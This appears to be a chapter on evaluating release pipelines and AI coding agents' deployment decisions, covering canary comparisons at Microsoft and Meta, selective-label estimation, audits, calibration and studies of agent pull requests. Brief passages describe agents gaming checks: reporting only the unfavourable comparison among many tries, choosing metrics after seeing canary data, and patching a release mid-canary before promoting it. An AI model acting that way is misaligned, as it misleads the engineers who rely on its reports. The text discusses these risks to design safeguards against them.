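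Agents make this problem more pressing because, unlike a developer refreshing a dashboard, they do not get tired. An agent can query the telemetry every few seconds and try another metric or time window whenever the result is unclear. If it then reports only the comparison that looked bad, a reviewer has to check the logged tool calls to learn how many others it tried. The pipeline should also give the agent a sequential test to call, so that it does not judge the raw numbers itself.

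### Gandalf at Microsoft

Comparing two versions works best when only one release is under way. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, more than 300 releases took place every day, and about 45% of clusters received several in a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to find out which release, if any, was causing trouble.

Gandalf first looks for unusual faults by forecasting the normal number of each kind from the previous 30 days and flagging any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then works out which release to blame. A fault is evidence against a release that reached the same machine before the fault occurred, with the most weight on releases in the previous hour, and evidence in favour of a release that arrived only afterwards. This filters out faults that were already common before a release began. Gandalf also rules out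 a release if too few of the machines with the fault had received it, and gives releases less weight as they get older. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the release.

Gandalf runs this analysis at two speeds. A fast layer covers the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower layer takes about three hours and covers 30 days of data to catch faults that take time to appear. One update to network software left old firmware on a type of hardware that the upgrade script had missed, and machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours later. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right release even though many others were in progress.

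Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures over eight months in software on the machines that run customers' programs. Its precision (the share of alarms that were right) was 92.4%, and its recall (the share of bad releases it caught) was 100%. The recall figure means that no bad release caused a high-impact incident, so smaller misses would not lower it.

Gandalf's reported precision is 94.9% and its reported recall is 99.8% for the services that manage the cloud. Two of its 39 alarms there were false, so its precision is 37 out of 39. It also missed two faults, so its recall by the usual definition is 37 out of 39 as well, or about 95%. The published 99.8% is close to the share of the 1,200 or so deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, which is a much easier standard because most deployments are sound. All estimates of this kind are also harder to make because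 nobody can see what a blocked release would have done in production.

Two of the cases show how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a true one at the time. When Gandalf stopped an update to the service that allocates computing resources, the team insisted from experience that the update had not caused the faults, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that its change was at fault. In the other case, Gandalf wrongly attributed a failure to a customer's update. That update had failed because it touched an important folder that an earlier update had deleted without any immediate effect.

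Gandalf also depended on what engineers knew about their own services. They could adjust it to reflect that one kind of timeout was usually noise, or that a certain exception nearly always meant a bug. When Li and colleagues removed these adjustments for new kinds of fault, recall fell by 73.2% and precision by 1.8%.

### Health checks at Meta

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account from a large operator. Every change to code or settings at Meta passes through a system that runs health checks at each stage of a release. Each check has a metric query, a limit, and a rule for which stages it applies to. The most useful limits compare machines that have the change with similar machines that don't, because daily and weekly swings in traffic then affect both groups. Some checks skip the smallest canaries, which have too little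 traffic to support a conclusion. If a check fails, most pipelines roll back automatically, while others pause and alert an engineer.

Meta's main difficulty was false alarms. Engineers stopped investigating checks that fired too often, and each unnecessary rollback delayed the releases behind it. Checks also went out of date as services changed. Meta therefore validates its checks daily by comparing each verdict with what happened next, including how an engineer handled the alert and whether someone released the same change again after a rollback. If the change goes through unaltered, the rollback was probably unnecessary. That inference can mislead, as in the case of the Azure manager who wanted to bypass Gandalf.

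Owners can also run a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see which real incidents it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Over a year, the false positive rate across Meta fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers checked the figure by classifying 500 randomly chosen failures and found it was only 0.5% too low. A sample of failed checks cannot show how many bad releases passed. KL and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a team could reach a very low false positive rate by loosening its checks until they caught nothing.

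Most owners never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults did more than helping individual teams write better ones. The defaults cover things common to every service, such as crashes, memory and errors, so they would not include the shop's delivery income.

Some changes affect many services at once. Uber analysed 500,000 commits to its shared Go codebase and found that 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% more than 1,000. Many of Uber's services can roll back automatically, but not every service will detect a problem that reaches it. Testing many services also produces more false alarms. If 100 services each tested one metric at the 5% level, a harmless change would be almost certain to trigger at least one alarm. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The same new error in ten services would be strong evidence, but a system can notice it only by combining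 their results.

### Language models in release verification

In Kayenta, Gandalf and Meta's system, people chose most of the metrics, and statistical rules or fixed limits turned the measurements into a verdict. A language model could take over either task.

Letting a model choose the metrics could help because it can read the change. Given a pull request that stores delivery prices, it might suggest comparing delivery income, which no default check would cover. A short, relevant list would also produce fewer false alarms than a hundred general metrics. The effect of engineers' adjustments on Gandalf's recall suggests that this sort of knowledge is valuable, but those engineers had investigated real failures. Meta says it is still exploring AI-assisted tuning of its checks, so its results are not evidence that a model can do this well.

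A model that picks metrics after seeing the canary's data can find one that looks bad or one that looks fine, so the 5% error rate no longer holds. An agent that also wrote the change may overlook the same side effect in both the code and the choice of metrics. The shop can reduce both risks by keeping a fixed set of metrics that the agent cannot remove and by recording any additions before the canary starts.

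A model's advantage in reading logs is that it can use what a message means, while older tools mostly count messages. OpsMx's *Interpreting the score*, which documents a commercial verification tool, describes a score based on differences between groups of similar log messages and on how the tool classifies them. A team can add a score for metrics. The documentation explains how the score is calculated, which doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

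Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a language model on the entire task of spotting bad changes. Their system, SCELM, describes each metric in a phrase such as "single spike" or "steady increase", then adds the details of the change and any log messages that first appeared after it. It retrieves similar past cases, and the model then gives a verdict with its reasoning. Each case takes about six or seven seconds.

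The SCELM team measured its verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. On three industrial datasets of 54, 364 and 33 cases, SCELM scored 1.000, 0.942 and 0.925. SCWarn, an older method that counts unfamiliar log messages without analysing their content, scored 0.878, 0.909 and 0.877. SCELM's lead is only about 0.03 on the largest dataset, and a few different verdicts could account for its lead on the smallest. The paper's section on experimental set-up names the datasets but leaves its other headings empty, so it does not explain how the team kept the past cases in the system's memory separate from the test cases. The results are promising, but they come from recorded cases and do not show how SCELM would perform when its verdicts stopped live releases.

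The wider literature is in a similar state. *LLM4Log* (2026), a systematic review of language models for log analysis, finds clear advantages in handling unfamiliar wording and combining evidence. It also finds important difficulties with evaluation, cost, privacy and ensuring that the models' conclusions are supported by the logs.

The designers of a statistical test can calculate its false alarm rate if its assumptions hold, but a language model's rate has to be measured. One way is to run the old version as both the canary and the baseline, so that any alarm is false. If the model raises none in 60 such trials, the shop can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 5%. To find out what the model misses, the shop can add known faults to a test canary, or replay past incidents as Meta does for new checks. It has to repeat these trials after each update to the model or the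 prompt. Until it has such results, a cautious shop would let the model add metrics, explain failures and ask for a hold, but leave promotion to a fixed test.

An agent can also spoil a comparison by repairing the canary during the trial. Suppose it sees errors in the first hour, patches the code and promotes the release after a quiet second hour. The evidence from the first hour is then about a different version from the one released. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deals with updates that agents make to themselves. It proposes that the candidate must not change during its canary and that any altered version should count as a new candidate. It also calls for a stop condition set in advance and for someone with explicit authority to stop the trial. If the agent under test can modify records or trigger outside actions, the paper suggests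 running it without letting its actions take effect, or requiring approval for each one.

### What a canary misses

Some faults do not show up in a comparison however much traffic it has. The clearest example is slow corruption of shared data. If the shop's canary writes some addresses to the order database in the wrong format, nothing fails until the warehouse prints labels the next day. The baseline reads the same database, so its customers are affected too, and the comparison shows no difference between the versions. Restoring the old version does not correct the addresses. Stored delivery prices can also become wrong later, because they match the carrier's prices only until the carrier changes them. The shop needs separate checks on the data, such as comparing a sample of stored prices with the carrier's current prices every hour.

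Canaries also miss faults that affect few people. Suppose customers who use screen readers make 0.02% of requests, and the new version fails for all of them. The overall error rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, which takes the canary about 12 hours to detect. If the shop measured these customers separately, about seven failures in the first hour would make the fault obvious. However, each additional group measured adds another chance of a false alarm. Measuring groups separately also doesn't help when a group is absent during the canary, such as businesses that order only at the end of the month.

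Security flaws usually produce no errors until someone exploits them. A release that accidentally removes a permission check might look like an improvement, because customers no longer see "access denied" messages. Finding such a flaw takes a code review or a deliberate attempt to break in.

Lastly, a feature may work as its author intended and still be unwelcome. If an agent changes the checkout to preselect the fastest delivery option, errors and response times may stay the same while income rises. Customers who paid for speed they did not want may complain weeks later or not return. A longer experiment that tracks repeat orders and refunds can detect some of this, but the shop first has to decide what it wants the feature to achieve.

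## Estimating how often the agent decides correctly

A canary comparison helps the shop judge one release. To judge the agent, the shop needs to know how often the agent decides correctly over hundreds of releases. The shop can't work that out from the release log alone, because most customers never use the releases that the agent holds. A held release may have served 5% of visitors for ten minutes, but nobody sees how it would have affected all visitors over a month.

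### Four cases, two of them hidden

An agent that chooses whether to promote or hold a release can promote a sound release, promote a harmful one, hold a harmful one or hold a sound one. The outcome of a promotion shows whether the release was sound, but the log of a hold looks the same whether the release was sound or harmful.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 releases. It promotes 900, of which 18 fail, and holds the other 100. The log would be the same whether 5 or 60 of the held releases were harmful, but the agent's performance would be very different.

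| | If 5 held releases were harmful | If 60 held releases were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted and sound | 882 | 882 |
| Promoted and harmful | 18 | 18 |
| Held and harmful | 5 | 60 |
| Held and sound | 95 | 40 |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| Share of harmful releases that the agent held | 22% | 77% |

The change failure rate is 2% in both columns. Without information about the held releases, the shop knows only that between 88.2% and 98.2% of the decisions were right.

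*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates this difficulty with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) argues that the core of the problem is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system the evaluators want to improve.

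The missing outcomes can also harm later versions of a system. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes this at the payments company Stripe, whose model blocked payments that looked fraudulent. After a year of blocking, Stripe retrained the model, and the new version performed much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the blocking, which had changed the data available for training, and only a little to fraudsters changing their methods.

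### Evidence from past releases

A team can sometimes test a decision rule on past releases that it wasn't applied to. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) did this at Meta, which delays risky changes during busy periods such as Black Friday. The researchers scored 181,052 past changes, 305 of which had caused serious incidents, and counted how many of those incidents a gate that held the riskiest changes would have prevented. With the risk model that Meta used in production, holding the riskiest 5% would have caught 18.7% of the incidents, and holding the riskiest half, 84.6%. The 5% gate would have held about 9,050 changes to stop 57 harmful ones. More than 99% of its holds would have been unnecessary, which may be acceptable for a weekend but probably not for a whole year.

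Kurup and colleagues tested their model for Amazon Prime Video on data from 2024. Prime Video's deployment freezes stop every change, although only about 5% of commits have historically caused incidents. The model had a precision of 0.926. Its recall was 0.788, so it would have cleared about a fifth of the harmful commits. Precision would be the same in live releases only if harmful commits were as common there as in the test data. In both studies, past data may also be less predictive if agents now write different kinds of changes.

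When no such history exists, a team may be able to use differences between decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which needs several people who handle similar cases but differ in leniency. Suppose the shop assigns releases at random to two managers. One promotes 95 of every 100 and the other promotes 85. The shop gives the agent the lenient manager's 95 promoted releases and has it remove the ten it rates riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 85 are known, so the shop can compare their failures with those among the stricter manager's 85. The shop doesn't have to guess how held releases would have turned out, but it can't test the agent on the five that even the lenient manager held.

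### Replay and shadow runs

The shop can also test the held releases without exposing customers to them. In a replay, it records real requests to the checkout page and later sends them to the held version in a test environment. It compares the responses with those of the old version. A replay can reveal crashes, delays and wrong delivery prices, and the shop can repeat it as often as it likes. But the recorded requests came from customers using the old page. If the new page hides the payment button, the recording still contains payment requests, so the replay does not reveal the problem.

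A shadow run copies live requests to the held version, while customers receive only the old version's answers. The held version therefore runs on current data and traffic. The shop has to block it from charging cards, sending emails or writing to the real order database, and blocking these actions can hide faults in them. Giving the held version its own copy of the database lets the shop check what it writes, at additional cost.

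*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* proposes a different kind of replay, which feeds at least 100 past incidents to the agent and records what the agent would have decided. This can test a new model or prompt safely, but if the agent chooses to promote a release that the team held, the replay cannot show how that release would have turned out.

### Releasing some held changes at random

The most direct way to learn what held releases would do is to release a few of them. The shop picks 20 of the 100 at random and gives each a small share of traffic, with automatic rollback and an engineer watching. Each release also gets a separate copy of the database, which limits how much of the system it can affect if it goes wrong. If 12 of the 20 fail, the shop estimates that 60% of the held releases were harmful.

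A sample of 20 leaves a lot of uncertainty. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.6), n is the sample size (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 39% to 78%. The shop can therefore rule out the column with 5 harmful releases. But if the 18 known failures are the only ones, the agent may have caught between 68% and 81% of the harmful releases. Four times as many trials with the same failure rate would narrow the interval to between 49% and 70%.

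Isolation makes the trials safer but less realistic, since a release with its own database cannot corrupt the shared one. The shop should also exclude releases that would be irresponsible to try, such as one that removes a permission check, which means the estimate doesn't cover them.

Stripe took a similar risk by letting through some payments that its fraud model would have blocked. In an example Manapat invented, a model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. The company lets 5% of those through at random. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which suggests 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%.

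### Inverse-propensity weighting

Letting every blocked payment through with the same probability wastes some of the losses that a company is willing to bear. Manapat recommends letting more through near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the highest scores. The company then has to correct for the unequal chances by weighting each observed outcome by one divided by its probability of release. This is inverse-propensity weighting. For the shop, it estimates the share of all releases that are harmful:

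Harmful share = (1/N) × Σ (Rᵢ × Yᵢ / eᵢ)

- N is the total number of releases, and Σ adds the results for all of them.
- Rᵢ is 1 if release i reached customers, and 0 if it did not.
- Yᵢ is 1 if release i caused harm, and 0 if it did not. The shop needs this value only when Rᵢ is 1.
- eᵢ is the propensity, the probability that release i would reach customers. The pipeline must record it before the random draw.

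The 900 promoted releases each had a propensity of 1, so each of their 18 failures counts once. The held releases each had a propensity of 0.2, so each of their 12 failures counts five times, for a total of 60. The estimate is 78 harmful releases in 1,000, or 7.8%.

Suppose the shop instead tries 16 of 40 borderline holds (a propensity of 0.4) and 6 of 60 clear-cut ones (a propensity of 0.1). If six of the first group and five of the second fail, the estimate is 6/0.4 + 5/0.1, or 65 harmful holds. One more failure among the clear-cut cases would raise the estimate by ten. Stripe had an extreme version of this problem. It let through one in 10,000 of its highest-scoring payments, so each one let through had a weight of 10,000, and the company's estimates jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day measurement window.

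Stripe can use the same records to test a rule it has never applied. To evaluate a higher blocking threshold, it repeats the calculation with the new threshold and the old weights. It can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many random samples of the records, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the result varies.

Inverse-propensity weighting fails completely if some kinds of change have no chance of being released, because no observed case can represent them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections also break down when that chance is close to zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for getting a single estimate instead of a range. Every case must have a probability of release safely above zero,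 and among cases with the same recorded details, release must not depend on the outcome the case would have had. Random selection satisfies the second condition, but a manager's choice usually doesn't. Suppose the agent holds 100 changes and engineers release 20 of them because they believe those 20 are safe. If two fail, that 10% failure rate is little evidence about the other 80.

The cases must also be independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advises allowing or blocking the whole payment session. Similarly, the shop would have to count two releases with the same faulty library as one trial.

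### Comparing the agent with people

A company might skip the random draw and compare the agent's changes with everyone else's. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews code changes and merges some without a human reviewer. RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Reverts were a third as common among the changes it reviewed as among other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common.

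These figures are reassuring about the process as a whole, but they don't show that RADAR reviews better than people. RADAR accepts only changes that a separate model, whose main purpose is to predict production incidents, has scored as low-risk. In the earlier Meta data, the riskier half of changes caused 84.6% of incidents, about 5.5 times as many as the safer half, even without RADAR. Selecting low-risk changes may explain much of the difference.

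Meta later relaxed the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. It could then see outcomes for changes that RADAR could not previously have approved, but the before-and-after comparison may also reflect other developments at the company. Sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers would give a fairer comparison.

### Random audits and the rule of three

Besides looking at outcomes, a reviewer can audit a decision by reading its record and judging whether the agent chose well on the evidence it had. This works for holds as well as promotions and doesn't have to wait for slow failures to appear. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions by language models, notes that a list of correct choices is often impractical to obtain. Auditors have to work out the correct choice in each case, and they can be wrong.

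The software team should choose which of the agent's decisions to audit at random. If auditors examine only decisions that led to incidents, they will learn a lot about those failures, but they can't estimate how often the agent is wrong. The team should also hide the outcomes from the auditors, who might otherwise judge a careful decision harshly because it ended badly.

If auditors check 300 random decisions and find no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 decisions, this is 1%, so the auditors can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

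| To rule out an error rate above | Audits needed, all without an error | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 hours |

If the auditors do find errors, the Wilson interval applies again. Three errors in 300 decisions give an estimated error rate of 1%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%.

The result applies only to the mix of decisions in the sample. If one decision in ten is a hold, an audit of 300 will include about 30 holds. Even if all 30 are correct, the error rate for holds could still be as high as about 10%, so the shop may want to audit more holds and weight the results by the inverse of their selection probabilities. By the same rule, a short clean record is weak evidence of a low incident rate. To qualify for RADAR at Meta, the instructions for a given type of automated change must go 60 days without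 a production incident and meet other requirements, such as a low revert rate and a minimum number of merged changes. In the earlier Meta data, about 0.17% of all changes caused a serious incident. A set of instructions that had produced 300 changes without a serious incident could still have a true rate almost six times that average.

### Intervention accuracy

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* defines intervention accuracy as the share of an agent's decisions that agree with experts' later judgements, and sets a target of 85%. The paper's results do not show whether an agent can reach this target, because it describes them as "anonymized/simulated" and gives the accuracy as 85.2% in its table but 87.5% in its text.

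A single accuracy figure can mislead even when the measurement is sound. If 60 of the shop's 100 held releases were harmful, the agent was right 94.2% of the time, but a script that promoted everything would have been right 92.2% of the time. If only 5 were harmful, the script would have been right 97.7% of the time and the agent 88.7%. Any accuracy threshold for giving an agent more authority therefore needs a comparison with a simple rule like this one.

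The shop should also report the two kinds of error separately, because they do different kinds of harm. A needless hold may delay a faster checkout page by a day, while a wrong promotion may lose orders. Li and colleagues found that teams using Gandalf at Microsoft disagreed about which error mattered more. Teams with few engineers wanted alarms only for real problems, while teams with critical services wanted to catch every fault. During an urgent security update to millions of machines, Microsoft tuned Gandalf to catch as much as possible and had enough engineers to investigate the extra alarms.

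### Override rate

A low override rate may mean that the agent is good or that its reviewer is not paying attention. The rate depends on three quantities:

Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of errors that the reviewer reverses, and f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Suppose one agent is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewer reverses 90% of the errors and 0.2% of the correct decisions. The override rate is about 2%. Another agent is wrong 10% of the time, and its reviewer reverses a fifth of the errors and none of the correct decisions. The override rate is again 2%, but 8% of the decisions that take effect are wrong, compared with about 0.4% for the first agent.

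To distinguish these situations, the shop can add some decisions it knows are wrong to the review queue, with safeguards that prevent them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer catches. It can also have a second person independently review a random sample of approved decisions. Review times provide weaker evidence. A reviewer who approves a database change in four seconds has probably not read it, but a longer delay may only mean that the reviewer was away.

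A high override rate is also ambiguous because the person overriding the agent may be wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. Engineers may do better because they often have information about a release that the agent lacks. Still, the shop should check overrides against later outcomes instead of counting each one as an error by the agent.

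### Stated confidence and calibration

Some systems let an agent act alone only when it reports high confidence. Meta's automated reviewer, for example, can accept a change only with a score of at least 8 out of 10. Such a score is calibrated if decisions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To check this, the shop groups randomly audited decisions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that the auditors judged right. The figures below are invented.

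| Stated confidence | Decisions audited | Average confidence | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 40 | 65% | 65% | 50% to 78% |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 60 | 76% | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 100 | 86% | 76% | 67% to 83% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 200 | 95% | 85% | 79% to 89% |

This agent is well calibrated at lower scores and overconfident at higher ones. Its scores are still somewhat informative, since it is right 82% of the time at 0.8 or above and 71% of the time below. But the higher scores imply that about 8% of those decisions are wrong, and 18% actually are. The shop could raise the threshold or convert the scores using the table, then check them again on new decisions.

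*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* explains that a risk score a language model writes as text may be unreliable because the model has no common scale across examples, so a 7 for one change may not mean the same as a 7 for another. The researchers instead trained models to label changes as risky or safe, and used the probability that a model assigned to each label. These probabilities rank changes more consistently, but without correction they would probably be far too high, because one in six changes in the training data had caused a serious incident, compared with about one in 600 in reality.

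### Waiting for delayed outcomes

Recent decisions tend to look better than older ones because their faults have had less time to appear. The network update that Gandalf traced at Microsoft didn't begin to crash machines until a day after it arrived, and a cardholder may take two months to dispute a fraudulent payment.

Newer promotions can show a lower failure rate simply because they have had less time to fail. Suppose the shop's 900 promotions consisted of 300 made thirty days ago, 300 made a week ago and 300 made yesterday. So far, nine of the oldest group have failed, six of the middle group and three of the newest, which gives failure rates of 3%, 2% and 1%. A manager might credit the decline to a recent update to the agent, but the same rates would appear with no improvement if each group had three failures on its first day, three more by the end of the first week and another three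 by day thirty.

One remedy is a fixed observation window. The shop could judge every release at 30 days and leave newer ones out of the count. Stripe similarly leaves a 60-day gap between the last payments it uses to test a model and the present. A longer window catches more failures but delays the result, and the shop may have replaced the agent's model by then. A team can also compare groups at the same age, such as first-day failures before and after an update. Here all three groups had a first-day rate of 1%.

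Survival analysis uses the recent releases as well, counting each one only for as long as the shop has observed it. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still free of failure at age t is

S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ)

where Π multiplies the terms for every period j up to age t, dⱼ is the number of failures in that period, and nⱼ is the number of releases that entered the period without a failure and remained under observation. On the first day, 9 of 900 releases fail. During the rest of the first week, 6 of the 594 still under observation fail, and from then until day thirty, 3 of 294. The estimate is (1 − 9/900) × (1 − 6/594) × (1 − 3/294), or 97%. The shop should therefore expect 3% of promotions to fail within thirty days, or 27 of the 900, and not the 18 seen so far. If 60 of the held releases were harmful, the share of harmful releases that the agent caught falls from 77% to 69%.

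This calculation assumes that newer releases will fail at the same pace as older ones, which may be wrong if the agent or its work has changed. It also assumes that the reason observation stops is unrelated to the risk of failure. A rollback based on early signs of trouble breaks that assumption because it removes the releases most likely to fail later. Daily releases cause a different problem because no version stays in production for thirty days, though a faulty change may remain in the code across many versions. The shop therefore has to follow each change across later releases and count a failure against the change that caused it.

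## What happens to agents' code changes after they are merged

Writing and merging code leaves a fuller public record than any other decision described so far. Much of the research on it uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025. Marks such as a branch name or the account that opened the request identify the agent, but they are not always reliable. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) counts 932,791 agent pull requests in the full dataset. To leave out inactive and experimental repositories, researchers usually keep only those with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

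### What merging and rejection show

That smaller set has 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 repositories. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that 71.5% were merged, 21.6% were closed without merging and 6.9% were still open.

The merge rate varies widely between agents. The table below combines AIDev figures from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) with figures from a later dataset in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026). The later dataset covers 489 popular Python repositories up to November 2025 and leaves out requests that were still open.

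| Agent | AIDev pull requests | Merged | Later Python pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 6,057 | 90.0% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 1,259 | 69.4% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 1,355 | 37.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 541 | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 219 | 75.8% |
| All | 33,596 | 71.5% | 9,428 | 77.4% |

Codex supplied nearly two-thirds of the AIDev pull requests, and without it the merge rate is only 51%. The agents' ranking also depends on the dataset. Copilot ranks last in AIDev but ahead of Cursor and Devin in the later collection.

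Some of the gap between agents comes from how people use them. Rahman and colleagues explain that developers who use Codex normally look at its work before opening a pull request, so a failed attempt may never enter the data. Copilot works on issues that developers assign to it, and its failed attempts are more likely to be visible. The type of work matters too. Ehsani and colleagues found that 84% of agents' documentation changes merged, compared with 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

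A merge shows that somebody with permission accepted the change, which is weak evidence that it is correct. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the discussion and history of 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1%, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a change or made one. In another 15.4%, the agent revised its work after feedback or a reviewer added commits, so a person contributed to the result.

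Rejection is also a poor measure of error. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected requests and found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test, in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as another change having already done the job. The remaining 33.1% showed no evidence of why they were rejected. Agent failures therefore account for at least 35.7% of these rejections. The share would be 68.8% if all the unexplained rejections were agent failures, and about 53% if agent failures were as common among them as among the explained ones.

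Other samples had similar results. Of 600 rejected requests that Ehsani and colleagues selected, 228 closed without any meaningful human attention, 142 duplicated other work and 133 had faults in the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% of the requests in its sample. That is twice the unexplained share in Peralta and colleagues' sample, probably in part because Peralta and colleagues left out requests without any human comment and accepted failed tests as an explanation. Some closures don't involve a person, since Devin withdraws its own requests when they become inactive.

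### Follow-up fixes

A better test of a merged change is whether somebody later has to fix it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars and compared them with 5,044 merged human ones.

A later change counted as a candidate fix if it merged in the same repository within 30 days of the original change, was labeled a bug fix, and changed at least one of the same files. Files that almost every pull request touches, such as change logs, did not count. Two people read 50 pairs of original changes and candidates to decide whether the candidate repaired the original, and agreed on 45. A language model graded the other 4,716 pairs. In a further sample, one of the two people confirmed 54 of the 60 fixes that the model had identified.

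Among the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a candidate fix (a later bug fix in the same file), but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting every candidate as a repair of the agent's work would overstate the repair rate about fivefold.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human merges from the same period. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges and 2.34% of 4,063 human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

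The true gap may be smaller, because the search covered only pull requests in AIDev, which has just 6,618 human ones, from 818 repositories. In their 489 Python repositories, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found more than 211,000 closed pull requests that did not come from the five agents. Some of those came from other bots, but AIDev probably lacks most human-written fixes. People usually fix each other's changes, so the missing fixes would lower the measured human rate more than the agents' rate.

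The same gap affects the figures on who makes the repairs. Of 263 verified fixes to agents' merges, the same agent opened 69.6%, a person 27.4% and a different agent 3.0%. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own merges, and Codex 59%. AIDev's human pull requests also stop at the end of June 2025, a month before the agents' pull requests, so the search could find almost no fixes by people for merges in late June. The agents' real share of the fixes is probably lower.

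"The same agent" here means the same product, perhaps with a newer model and a different developer in charge. The figures show who opened the repair, not who noticed the fault. If a customer of the online shop reports a wrong delivery price and a developer asks Codex to correct it, the fix counts as Codex repairing its own work, even though Codex didn't find the error.

The number of commits in a pull request could help the shop choose which merges to check again. Among pull requests in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix after merging.

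### How long the code survives

Rahman and colleagues tested the concern that agents' code is disposable, meaning that developers merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed each of 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. They examined every later commit on the main branch, so their method does not depend on how many human pull requests AIDev contains.

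By the end of 2025, developers and agents had changed 28.0% of the lines agents wrote and 34.5% of the lines people wrote. Within the same repository, agents' lines were changed at 0.83 times the rate of human lines (interval 0.75 to 0.93). The rates did not differ in the first two weeks, when disposable code should have been most noticeable. The gap appeared later and came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as people's.

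These figures weight every pull request equally. If every line counts equally instead, a few enormous pull requests dominate, and the ratio becomes 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference. The data therefore do not support the idea that agents' code is disposable, and they only weakly support the idea that it lasts longer.

A line may survive because it works, because nobody has found the fault in it, or because nobody uses that part of the program. To look for hidden faults, Rahman and colleagues classified by purpose the commits that changed the lines. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed human lines, a difference that chance could explain. One version of the classification matched parts of words, so it counted commits as security work if "auth" appeared in the co-author line that agents add. This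 error raised the share of testing and security commits among changes to agents' code from 3.9% to 29.7%.

These results can be consistent with a higher rate of follow-up fixes. A repair that only adds code, such as the missing check for products without a weight, leaves all of the agent's lines in place, so it would count as a fix in one study while the agent's lines would still count as surviving code in the other.

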